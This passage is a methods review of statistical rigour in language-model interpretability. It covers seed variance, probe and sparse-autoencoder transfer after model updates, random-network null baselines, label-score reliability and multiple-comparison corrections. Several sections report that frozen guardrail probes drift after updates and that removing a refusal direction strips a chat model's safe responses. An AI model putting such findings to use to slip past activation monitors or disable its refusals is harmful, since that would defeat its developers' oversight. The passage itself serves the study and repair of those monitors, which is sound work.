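Sellam and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. On a test of which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy barely varied, at 62.6% with a margin of 1.2 points, but gender bias varied widely. The correlation between a model's bias for each occupation and the occupation's real gender balance ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a researcher who tested only one of the models could have found almost no bias or a great deal.

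Their Multi-Bootstrap measures uncertainty from seeds and test items together. If $\ell_{si}$ is the result for seed $s$ on item $i$, the overall estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n_s n_x}\sum_{s=1}^{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_x}\ell_{si}$$

The method draws $n_s$ seeds with replacement, separately draws $n_x$ items with replacement, and recomputes the average over the chosen combinations. After, say, 1,000 repetitions, the spread of these averages approximates the error of $\hat\theta$. When Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias, the $p$-value was 0.132 when they resampled both seeds and items, 0.053 when they resampled only items, and 0.005 when they resampled only seeds. In the apology study, the team should resample whole templates rather than single sentences.

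Paired comparisons are more sensitive. Sellam and colleagues also further trained each of the 25 models on text with swapped gender pronouns, then resampled each model together with its retrained version. The bias correlation fell by 0.162 on average ($p = 0.001$).

Models trained from different seeds agreed much less in their individual neurons than in their overall accuracy. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models over 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning that neurons in the other models consistently activated on the same inputs. The label for a randomly chosen neuron will therefore usually not fit any single neuron in another run, although that run may represent the same concept across several neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80% of universal neurons stay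 universal at later checkpoints and that removing them makes the model's predictions worse.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the Pythia series to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They refitted probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, and found similar results across seeds. The models agreed less on answers to multiple-choice questions. Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was only about 0.5 between seeds.

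Two of the ten 410M runs were outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss and poor final accuracy. A researcher who studied only one of the ten, picked at random, would have had a 20% chance of getting an outlier and no other runs to compare it with. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) gives a smaller example. Its four seeds produced very similar overall structure, but one developmental stage, in which a group of tokens split off from the rest, appeared only in seeds 1 and 2. A study of just those two seeds could have concluded that the stage occurs in every run.

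### Why one model gives no error estimate

Suppose the team repeats its search on $n$ models from different seeds and records how well the apology feature it finds in each separates held-out templates, measured by Cohen's $d$. The 95% interval for the average over all possible seeds is

$$\bar d\pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between the models and $t_{n-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of Student's $t$ distribution. Calculating $s$ involves dividing by $n-1$, which is zero for one model. More templates or sentences cannot fill this gap, because they only make the estimate for that one model more precise.

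| Seeds | Half-width of the interval, in units of $s$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | Undefined |
| 2 | 8.98 |
| 3 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 25 | 0.41 |

If models trained from two seeds gave values of 2.2 and 1.8, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from about −0.5 to 4.5, even though the two results are similar. With five seeds and the same sample standard deviation $s$, the interval would be about one-seventh as wide.

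The formula requires independent training runs, so eight checkpoints from one run count as a single seed. Each new language model also needs its own SAE, so $s$ includes variation between SAE runs. The team could separate this from the variation between language models by training several SAEs per model. Retraining a frontier model five times for a labelling study is unrealistic, and small public models can give only a rough idea of the variation to expect at larger sizes.

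### Probes after an update

Updates are easier to study because developers release them anyway. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, did so in only 0.8–3.3%. The frequency of such drops also depended on what the probes detected. It was 57% for probes for personal information and 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording.

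New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in the 42 cases tested. The information was therefore usually still present, but the old direction no longer captured it well.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found almost no loss in performance when probes from four base models were applied to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe measures activations only along its own direction, so changes perpendicular to that direction do not affect its score.

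These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of similarly worded safe and unsafe prompts, and Duan used the same prompts for the most stable of the four probes. A team that tested only this task would underestimate how often updates damage other probes.

A stable AUROC can also hide a practical failure. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed when the model changed. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution,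 a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the rate from 1% to 15%.

Restoring a probe's AUROC on a new model does not always restore its false-positive rate, which may need a separate repair. Duan fitted a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's, using unlabelled texts processed by both. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, although a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or scored above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that similar maps preserved the AUROC but often left the false-positive rate far from its target. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of their study.

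### Dictionaries after fine-tuning

Researchers also reuse dictionaries across checkpoints. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a dictionary of 2.1 million features, trained on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to analyse fine-tuned versions of the model. Researchers usually justify this reuse by pointing to how well the dictionary reconstructs the other model's activations. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues in which a base dictionary preserved 98.85% of a Mistral-7B chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. The same approach worked poorly on the first Gemma 2B model.

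Even if a dictionary reconstructs another checkpoint's activations well, its feature labels may no longer apply. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) applied dictionaries trained on base models to chat models from three families. The share of unexplained variance rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2–3% when the model changed too. But on the 13–17% of tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed most, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

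A label given to a feature in one checkpoint may not describe its role in another. In a study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the base model and the 64 that responded most in the chat model. Only five features were in both sets. They then combined each set into a direction and removed that direction from the chat model's activations. Removing the chat model's direction reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, but removing the base model's direction reduced it only to about 70%. Part of the difference may come from the format, because the base model has no chat template and its activations had to be read at a different kind of token.

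Changes during the original training raise the same problem. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) reports that feature directions keep moving after their meaning has formed and settle only late in training. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a dictionary fitted to the final output weights of Pythia-160M failed on early checkpoints. Updating the dictionary can restore reconstruction, but *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee how individual features are organised. After an update, the team should therefore rerun the apology corpus and check the label for feature 9,310 directly.

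### From one model family to another

Moving a probe to another model family requires a mapping between the two activation spaces. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used 600 unlabelled sentences to fit a rotation for each of 30 pairings among six models. On three tasks about harmful prompts and mathematics, transferred probes kept 94–99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained directly on the target model. They kept 86% on true and false statements.

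Transfer was much worse for sycophancy, where the probe had to predict whether the target model would change its answer to match the user's opinion. A probe trained on the target model had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for a transferred probe. The models often changed their answers on different prompts, so a transferred probe could reproduce its original predictions exactly and still be wrong about the new model. Whether a text contains an apology doesn't depend on the model reading it, so a probe for apologies in text is more likely to transfer than a probe for a model's tendency to apologise.

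*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes one dictionary for several models, with adapters that translate each model's activations into a common space. Each input activates 32 features, and about 24 of them are the same for any two models, even when one of the models was not used to train the dictionary. This makes a shared label possible, but some of the agreement comes from the method, because the adapters are meant to make the models comparable. To test a shared apology label, the team would still have to check it separately in each model, on templates that were not used to train the adapters or the dictionary.

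## Comparison with random models, dictionaries and labels

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance. The error was obvious because everyone knew in advance that a dead fish could not respond to the photographs.

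Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, applied the same test to language models. They ran 300 film-review sentences through a copy of BERT with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe identified positive reviews better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because even a random network preserves information about which words a text contains.

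Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against alternatives. They define the error of an explanation $e$ as

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathcal C),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question about the model $\mathcal C$, $\mu$ is the distribution of questions that matter, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from the explanation, and $D$ measures how far that answer is from the true one. On the original apology corpus, the explanations "it detects apologies" and "it detects the word 'sorry'" have the same error for feature 9,310. The task is therefore non-identifiable: several explanations fit equally well.

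### What each comparison holds fixed

Running the analysis on a BERT with random weights is one kind of null comparison. Others make a different part of the study random.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Made random | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised model | Architecture, texts, analysis | All the model's weights | Does the result require a trained model? |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | The above, plus the vector for each token | The layers after the embeddings | Does the result require more than trained token vectors? |
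| Random or frozen dictionary | Language model and its activations | Some of the SAE's weights | Does the result require learned features? |
| Shuffled labels | Model, dictionary, activations | Which texts count as apologies | Would the search do as well on an arbitrary grouping? |
| Random direction of equal norm | Model, place and size of the edit | Direction of the edit | Does this direction matter more than others? |

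Noël's sign-flipped directions are similar to shuffled labels. In the apology study, the team should shuffle labels by template rather than by sentence. But a detector of the word "sorry" would beat shuffled labels as easily as an apology detector would, because the word correlates with the true labels and not with the shuffled ones. Null comparisons therefore complement crossed designs but don't replace them.

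Changing the baseline can change the conclusion. Méloux and colleagues trained sentiment probes on every layer of trained BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. The probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers were distinguishable from those on the random copies. The other layers can still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

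A third test probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of place names. The null model had random layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, clearly above the null. If the baseline had been guessing, the layers would have appeared responsible for all the location information already in the embeddings.

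### How automatic label scoring works

In automatic label scoring, one language model (the explainer) describes a feature, and another (the scorer) uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new passages. There are several ways to score the prediction:

- **Simulation** asks for a predicted activation at every token and correlates the predictions with the real values.
- **Detection** asks which passages activate the feature.
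- **Fuzzing** marks some tokens in each passage and asks whether they are the ones that activate the feature.
- **Purity** has the scorer grade how well natural passages fit the description, then measures whether the fitting ones have the highest activations.

A wrong label can still score high. If the active passages for feature 9,310 all contain "sorry" and the inactive ones are random web text, the label "apologies" will predict the difference almost perfectly, even if the feature responds only to the word "sorry". A low score is also ambiguous because, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, this procedure mixes the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the feature.

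### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also used each model's untrained starting weights and two versions with fresh random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained ones. One of these versions kept the trained embeddings. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

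On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing AUROCs for the trained and random models overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. Above-chance scores are therefore not specific to trained models. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models.

One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most passages. Suppose the input is $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where $z$ has few active entries and $\varepsilon$ is noise. After multiplication by a random weight matrix $W$,

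$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed, but the same sparse $z$ remains for an SAE to find. Real networks are not linear, however. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random layers can make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect dominates.

In the apology study, a random model's dictionary could therefore easily contain a "sorry" feature. That feature would separate the original apologies from the complaints just as well as feature 9,310 does, and the description "activates on 'sorry'" would be correct and score highly. The high score would not be evidence that the model had learned something about apologies.

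Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores missed. For each feature, they computed the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. With logarithms to base 2, a feature active only on "sorry" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, whereas features from random models remained concentrated on one or a few tokens. High entropy is not proof of an abstract concept, because the control with random token vectors had high entropy as well.

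### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and restricted the SAE instead. They first tested SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. Each example combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and the SAEs also had 3,200 entries. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%.

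The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. Under the distribution used, the most common 7–9% of features account for roughly 50–59% of all activations, so the SAEs missed a smaller share of the activations than of the features. The test also has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions, with 20 in 100, compared with about 160 in 2,304 for the SAEs in the next experiment.

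That experiment used real activations from Gemma-2-2B and three baselines, none of them entirely random. The table gives results at layer 12 for one SAE design, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | What training could change | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Encoder; decoder directions within a cosine of 0.8 of their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
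| Frozen decoder | Encoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | Decoder and activation thresholds | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a profession or a language, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing tests whether replacing the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", for example, changes the country the model gives without changing the language spoken there. Korznikov and colleagues report summary scores of 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 on label scoring.

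The first two baseline figures come from different baselines. The frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on probing but is far behind on editing, and the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure in the table. In one-sided tests across models, layers and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30.

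The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction leaves a perpendicular component of length 0.6, which training can point anywhere. A decoder direction could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature unrelated to its starting point, whereas unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given true feature. This rules out close alignment, but the decoder could still learn a substantial amount. Their stricter version, with a minimum cosine of 0.95, is more persuasive, since the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637.

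Some of the near-ties on editing are weak evidence about the dictionaries. The score averages whether the intended attribute changed and whether the others stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, the test hardly worked for either one baseline or the fully trained SAE of the same design. The baseline explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet scored 0.485 on editing, while the trained SAE scored 0.527.

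### How stable are the scores?

A close result between an SAE and its baseline is informative only if the scores are precise enough to show a difference. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

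The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across repetitions. Values below 0.5 count as poor, and estimates can fall slightly below zero. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the passages | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
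| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Feature rankings changed substantially when the scores were computed on different passages from the same corpus. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, so a team that selects features by label score could get a different list from each draw. Low agreement between corpora is less concerning, since a feature may be useful only for some kinds of text, but agreement was also low between two collections of general web text.

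An ICC can be near zero even when the scores vary only modestly between runs. If all features are about equally easy to describe, the variance between them is small and even modest noise will exceed it. Van der Ben and colleagues also report that the four pipeline choices together account for more variance than SAE architecture on every metric. However, this compares the sum of four sources of variance with a single source, and the architecture comparison covers only three SAEs per model. The result supports caution about small differences between designs, but more varied dictionaries might give a different result.

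Label scores averaged over many features vary much less than individual scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, five times on one unchanged SAE. The average label score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Individual scores could still be unstable, because if each feature's score had an independent error of 0.15, the average over 250 features would have an error of about 0.01. The average can therefore help compare dictionaries, but it doesn't show whether a particular feature's label is accurate.

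Chanin uses the standard deviation $s$ of the five runs to calculate the smallest difference between two single runs that is reliable at the 95% level, about $3.93s$. For sparse probing with one feature, this is 0.035, which is larger than the 0.03 gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder. For a variant that uses 113 datasets instead of five, it is 0.004.

Two SAEBench metrics can mislead, which is a worse problem than noise. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing features can damage a probe for one class without damaging probes for related classes. Spurious correlation removal tests whether removing features can reduce a bias, such as an association between doctors and men, in a probe trained on biased examples. When these tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as SAE training continued. On artificial data, the bias-removal score at its standard setting ranked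 a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

Sparse probing tracked dictionary quality on artificial data, but it saturated. With 16 features per probe, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, although the average cosine similarity between learned and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two dictionaries can therefore score almost the same on this test even when one is clearly better.

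### What a tie with a baseline shows

A tie shows that the metric does not separate the trained SAE from the baseline. It does not show that the trained features are meaningless. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{meaningful}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{not}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{meaningful})}{P(\text{not})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{meaningful})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not})}$$

Suppose 80% of meaningful features and 75% of other features pass a test. A pass then multiplies the odds that a feature is meaningful by only 1.07. This is very weak evidence for the feature, but it is not evidence against it. Evidence against the feature would require it to fail a test that meaningful features usually pass.

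Heap and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones. Korznikov and colleagues also accept it, describing their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a judgment of SAEs.

Defenders of SAEs made a similar case when the first version of the random-transformer study appeared. One commenter in the online thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued that random models still yield single-token features, which are the easiest kind to describe and score. The thread also quotes a test from Anthropic's first SAE paper (2023). The researchers found many single-token features in a one-layer model with random weights but could not make much sense of the rest, and concluded that training had created richer structure. The entropy results support this argument, as does Gerasimov and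 colleagues' finding that stable features largely disappear when the model's weights are random.

The single-token reply is weaker against the frozen dictionaries, because some of their features had descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Those SAEs learned some of their weights from a trained language model's activations, so they may have found real concepts despite the restrictions. Anyone who makes this reply also accepts that a word detector can earn an excellent label score, which is the point that matters most for feature 9,310.

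The most useful null for the apology team is a model with trained embeddings and random layers. The team would train an SAE on this model and run the same search. If the best feature from that SAE also reaches an AUROC of 0.94, the original corpus does not test what the trained model has learned beyond its token vectors. The team should then repeat the comparison on the crossed corpus, where "sorry" is equally common in apologies and complaints, so a pure "sorry" detector would score 0.5. If the trained model clearly outperforms the random one on this corpus across several seeds, that would be much better evidence than a high label score.

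## Selection effects and error estimates

Feature 9,310 ranked first among 16,384 features scored on ten apology templates and ten complaint templates. A language model gives the same activations every time it reads the same text, so the uncertainty in this ranking comes from the choice of texts. Different templates would have given every feature a somewhat different score, and some features that do not track apology would have scored well by chance. Researchers can mistake these chance results for discoveries if they ignore how many features they searched, test a feature on the same texts they used to select it, or count every sentence as a separate piece of evidence.

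### One search, 16,384 tests

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the feature does not really distinguish the two groups. If no feature in the dictionary tracked apology, testing all 16,384 features at p < 0.01 would still give about 164 false positives on average. Features that respond to similar texts tend to pass or fail the test together, so the number of false positives varies more from corpus to corpus, but the average stays the same.

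The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive at 5%, it requires a p-value below 0.05/16,384, or about 0.0000031. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee with slightly looser thresholds after the first. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected features. It sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $i$ for which

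$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i\,q}{m}$$

and selects the $i$ features with the smallest p-values, where $q$ is the rate that the researchers will tolerate. Every feature they searched counts towards $m$, including those they never mention. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing language models, applies Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg to all comparisons for this reason, and not only to those a user might want to report.

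These corrections protect only against chance findings. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and looked for SAE features that differed between the 61 prompts the model got wrong and the 239 it got right. Of 24,576 features, 146 passed Holm's correction. The top one, feature 17,491, had a Cohen's $d$ of 2.93 and a public label about cryptographic keys. It was responding to "the keys", one of eight objects that people hand over in the prompts. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that phrase and on 19 of the other 255. Across five random versions of the corpus, the failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one.

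The corrected p-value for this feature was below $10^{-10}$, but nearly all the evidence comes from one object. If each object, rather than each prompt, counts as one observation, the object with the highest activation has a 1 in 8 chance of also having the highest failure rate by luck.

### Measuring an effect on the texts that selected it

A feature can reach the top of a ranking because of a real effect, luck, or both. If researchers report its effect on the same texts used for the ranking, the estimate still includes any luck. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this circular analysis, or double dipping, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009).

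The inflation is modest if all 1,000 sentences in a corpus are independent. If no feature tracked apology, each feature's $d$ would have a standard error of about 0.063. The largest of 16,384 independent, normally distributed values lies about four standard errors above zero on average, so the best feature would have a $d$ of about 0.25, even though its expected $d$ on new sentences would be zero.

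Splitting data into training and test sets does not prevent selection bias if the selection used all the data before the split. Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated this with brain scans of people who looked at objects while performing one of two tasks. They used all the data to select brain locations where activity differed between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the type of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they selected locations without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task, and to about 75% for the type of object. An interpretability team would make the same mistake if it picked its top 100 features using all 1,000 sentences and then split those sentences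 into training and test sets.

Correcting for the number of tests during selection doesn't solve the problem either. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located it by comparing A with D, with a proper correction, and then compared A with B on the same data. At a threshold of 0.05, the second comparison gave a false positive in 20 of 100 runs. Similarly, if the team selects a feature because it responds more to apologies than to complaints, reusing the same apologies to compare its responses to apologies and thanks will exaggerate any contrast.

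Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one such analysis in 42% of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Another 14% gave too little detail to judge. The researchers did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distorted analysis was not always central and the distortion may often have been small.

The usual remedy is to select on one part of the data and measure on another. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature a "candidate" until it passes checks on an independent split. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divides the data into three parts, one for training the SAE, one for choosing each feature's concept and one for testing that choice. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features on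 7,063 prompts and made all their estimates on another 1,755.

In a designed corpus, all examples from the same template have to go on the same side of the split. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) checks whether effects have the same sign in the even-numbered and odd-numbered rows of a dataset, partly because its significance test treats examples that share templates as independent. But if neighbouring rows share a template, that template appears in both halves, which is the same weakness a random split has. When data are scarce, cross-validation can rotate the templates through the test set, as long as the team repeats the whole feature search in each round.

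### What 1,000 sentences are worth

Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Survey statisticians measure its cost with Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model evaluation:

$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+\rho\,(n-1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of sentences per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between two sentences from the same template. The variances assumed earlier for feature 9,310 imply a $\rho$ of about 0.59. With $\rho$ set to a round 0.5 and 50 sentences per template, the design effect is 25.5. Dividing 1,000 by 25.5 gives an effective sample size of about 39.

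The effective sample size cannot exceed 40, the number of templates divided by $\rho$, no matter how many fillers the team adds. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that items in a group count as one observation if they are perfectly correlated and as separate observations if they are uncorrelated. Its remedy, a clustered standard error, estimates where a dataset lies between these extremes.

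With an effective sample size of 39, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.32 instead of 0.063. Even if no feature tracked apology, the largest $d$ among the 16,384 features would be about 1.3, which would look like a large effect.

Feature 9,310 looks much weaker after this correction. Its difference of 4.5 is 6.3 times the template-level standard error of 0.71 calculated earlier. With ten templates per group, a one-sided $t$ test gives a p-value of about 0.000013. Multiplying this by 16,384 to correct for the search gives about 0.2, which would not count as significant.

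Treating related samples as independent, known as pseudoreplication, is also common in neuroscience, where several cells may come from one animal. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found this error in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Some recent interpretability work also leaves the problem unresolved. For example, Guo and colleagues calculate their intervals within groups of prompts that share a task, an answer and a length. They treat these groups as independent and mention inference over template clusters as a possible extension.

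Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum and says that with 11 to 20 clusters, a nominal 5% test produces false positives 8–12% of the time. The apology corpus has 20 templates, which falls within that range. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, and extends the criticism to clustered questions.

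### Shuffling whole templates

A permutation test does not need the normal approximation. The team averages each template's sentences, shuffles the labels "apology" and "complaint" among the 20 templates, and checks how often the shuffled labels give a difference at least as large as the real ones. There are 184,756 ways to label ten of the 20 templates as apologies. In the best possible result, every apology template has a higher average than every complaint template. Only the real labelling gives a difference that large, so the one-sided p-value is 1/184,756, or 0.0000054. Even a feature that separates the templates perfectly therefore misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0000031.

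| Templates per group | Possible labellings | Smallest one-sided p-value | Most features a Bonferroni correction at 5% can allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0040 | 12 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.0000054 | 9,237 |
| 11 | 705,432 | 0.0000014 | 35,271 |

One more template per group would make the threshold attainable, and 17 per group would be enough even for the dictionary of 34 million features. Without new templates, the team could select on five templates per group and test on the other five. Up to 12 candidates could then pass if they separated the test templates perfectly. Selecting on seven and testing on three, as suggested earlier, would allow only one candidate to pass, with a p-value of exactly 0.05.

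A max-statistic permutation test can use all 20 templates both to select a feature and to test it. For each shuffled labelling, the team repeats the whole search and records the highest score of any feature. The p-value for feature 9,310 is the share of shuffled labellings whose highest score equals or exceeds the feature's real score. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) advises calibrating a permutation test this way, over all the features searched and not only the contrast the researchers finally display.

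The test can succeed where Bonferroni fails because many features overlap. With AUROC as the score, a feature can perfectly separate at most one labelling, the one that calls its ten most active templates apologies. At worst, the 16,384 features separate 16,384 different labellings, 8.9% of the total, and the p-value is 0.089. But features with the same ten most active templates separate the same labelling, and a feature active on fewer than ten templates separates none, because of ties at zero. Feature 9,310 passes at the 5% level if the dictionary separates no more than 9,237 labellings. (If the team uses the difference in means instead of AUROC, it should first put the features on a common scale. Otherwise the features with the largest activations will supply most of the maxima.)

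Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses resampling in a similar way to search for differences in people's written answers. The method tests around 10,000 SAE features with only several hundred texts. It has more power than Bonferroni because it estimates how the features depend on one another instead of assuming the worst case. It can also limit the probability of $k$ or more false positives, which is less strict than limiting the probability of even one. In Carlson's main example, each participant writes one text, so it is reasonable to treat the texts as independent, whereas the apology team would have to resample templates.

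### A bound that covers every candidate

Yan and colleagues prove how far any candidate's score on a dataset can lie from its score in the population behind the dataset. Their theorem applies to a finite set of candidate labels and to texts sampled independently. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in AUROC is at most

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\pi(1-\pi)\,N}}$$

for all $M$ candidates at once, where $N$ is the number of texts and $\pi$ is the share that contain the concept. The proof starts from a bound for one candidate and divides $\delta$ by $M$, as Bonferroni does. Because the bound covers every candidate, it also covers the one that the search selects, whose true score is within $2r$ of the best available.

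The same argument applies to a designed corpus, which has one concept and many features, if $M$ is the number of features and the dictionary was fixed before the team sampled its texts. For 16,384 features, a balanced corpus and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about $5.2/\sqrt N$. With 1,000 independent texts, the bound is 0.16, so an observed AUROC of 0.94 implies a true value of at least 0.78. With 39 texts, the bound is 0.83, and the lower limit for the same observed AUROC is 0.11, which is too low to be useful.

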